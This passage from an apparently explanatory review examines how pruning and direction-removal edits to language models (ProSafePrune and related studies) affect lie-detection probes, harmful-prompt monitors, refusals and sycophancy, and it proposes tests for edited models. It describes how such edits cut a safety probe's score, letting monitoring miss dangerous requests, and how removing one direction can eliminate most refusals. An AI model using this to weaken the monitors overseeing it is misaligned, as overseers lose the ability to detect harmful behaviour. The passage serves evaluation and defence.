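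On every set of statements, classifiers trained on the pruned model's activations were less accurate than those trained on the original model's. The statements came from existing datasets, so the test measures whether the model's activations distinguish true from false statements. Fu and colleagues call this lie detection, but the test doesn't show whether the classifiers would detect the model's own lies.

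In their first attempt at a remedy, Fu and colleagues measured how well each layer separated true from false statements and removed fewer weights from the layers that did so best, which were in the middle of the model. This made the classifiers worse. They suspect that the scheme removed too many important weights from the early layers, and they got better results after restoring more of the weights there. The early layers therefore also needed protection, even though the signal was easier to read in the middle ones.

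ProSafePrune removes 16 directions from a few matrices, a far smaller change than zeroing half of all weights. But it affects monitoring more directly, because it is designed to weaken directions that distinguish harmful from safe prompts. In the earlier worked example, the edit cut a probe's score for harmful prompts by 66 percent. If a developer uses such a probe to flag dangerous requests, it might miss more of them after the edit, even if the model still refuses them.

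### Tests for a pruned model

A developer should first compare the edit with several random edits of the same size in the same matrices. Shihab and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues both did this, and the comparison is the best evidence that the directions or weights they chose mattered. Chen and colleagues report no such control. Comparing ProSafePrune with random rank-16 subspaces, scaled to remove as much weight, would show how much of the rise in compliance depends on the learned directions. The test prompts should come from datasets not used to build the edit, and should include new wordings and new kinds of request.

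Safety tests need more harmful prompts than most studies use. A developer would need about 580 prompts per model version to detect a rise in harmful answers from 2 to 4 percent at two standard errors, assuming the results are independent, whereas JailbreakBench supplied 100. The prompts should include jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, and developers should tune competing edits to the same compliance rate before comparing their safety.

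It helps to decide in advance how large a loss of general ability would be acceptable, then test the model on enough questions to rule out a larger one. Finding "no significant difference" on 200 questions doesn't rule that out. The tests should also cover different kinds of ability, including writing long answers. Shihab and colleagues used five reasoning benchmarks and tests of word prediction, coreference (working out which words refer to the same thing) and following instructions.

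Judging by the sycophancy results, the useful behaviours that most need testing are those that resemble the unwanted one. After an edit against sycophancy, the model should still accept a correction from a reliable source. After an edit against over-refusal, it should still ask for missing information and admit when it can't do something. Joad and colleagues found that removing one direction could eliminate most refusals of eleven different kinds, so these behaviours are at risk. Any probe or filter that reads the model's activations also needs to be retested on the edited model, and retrained if it misses more than before.
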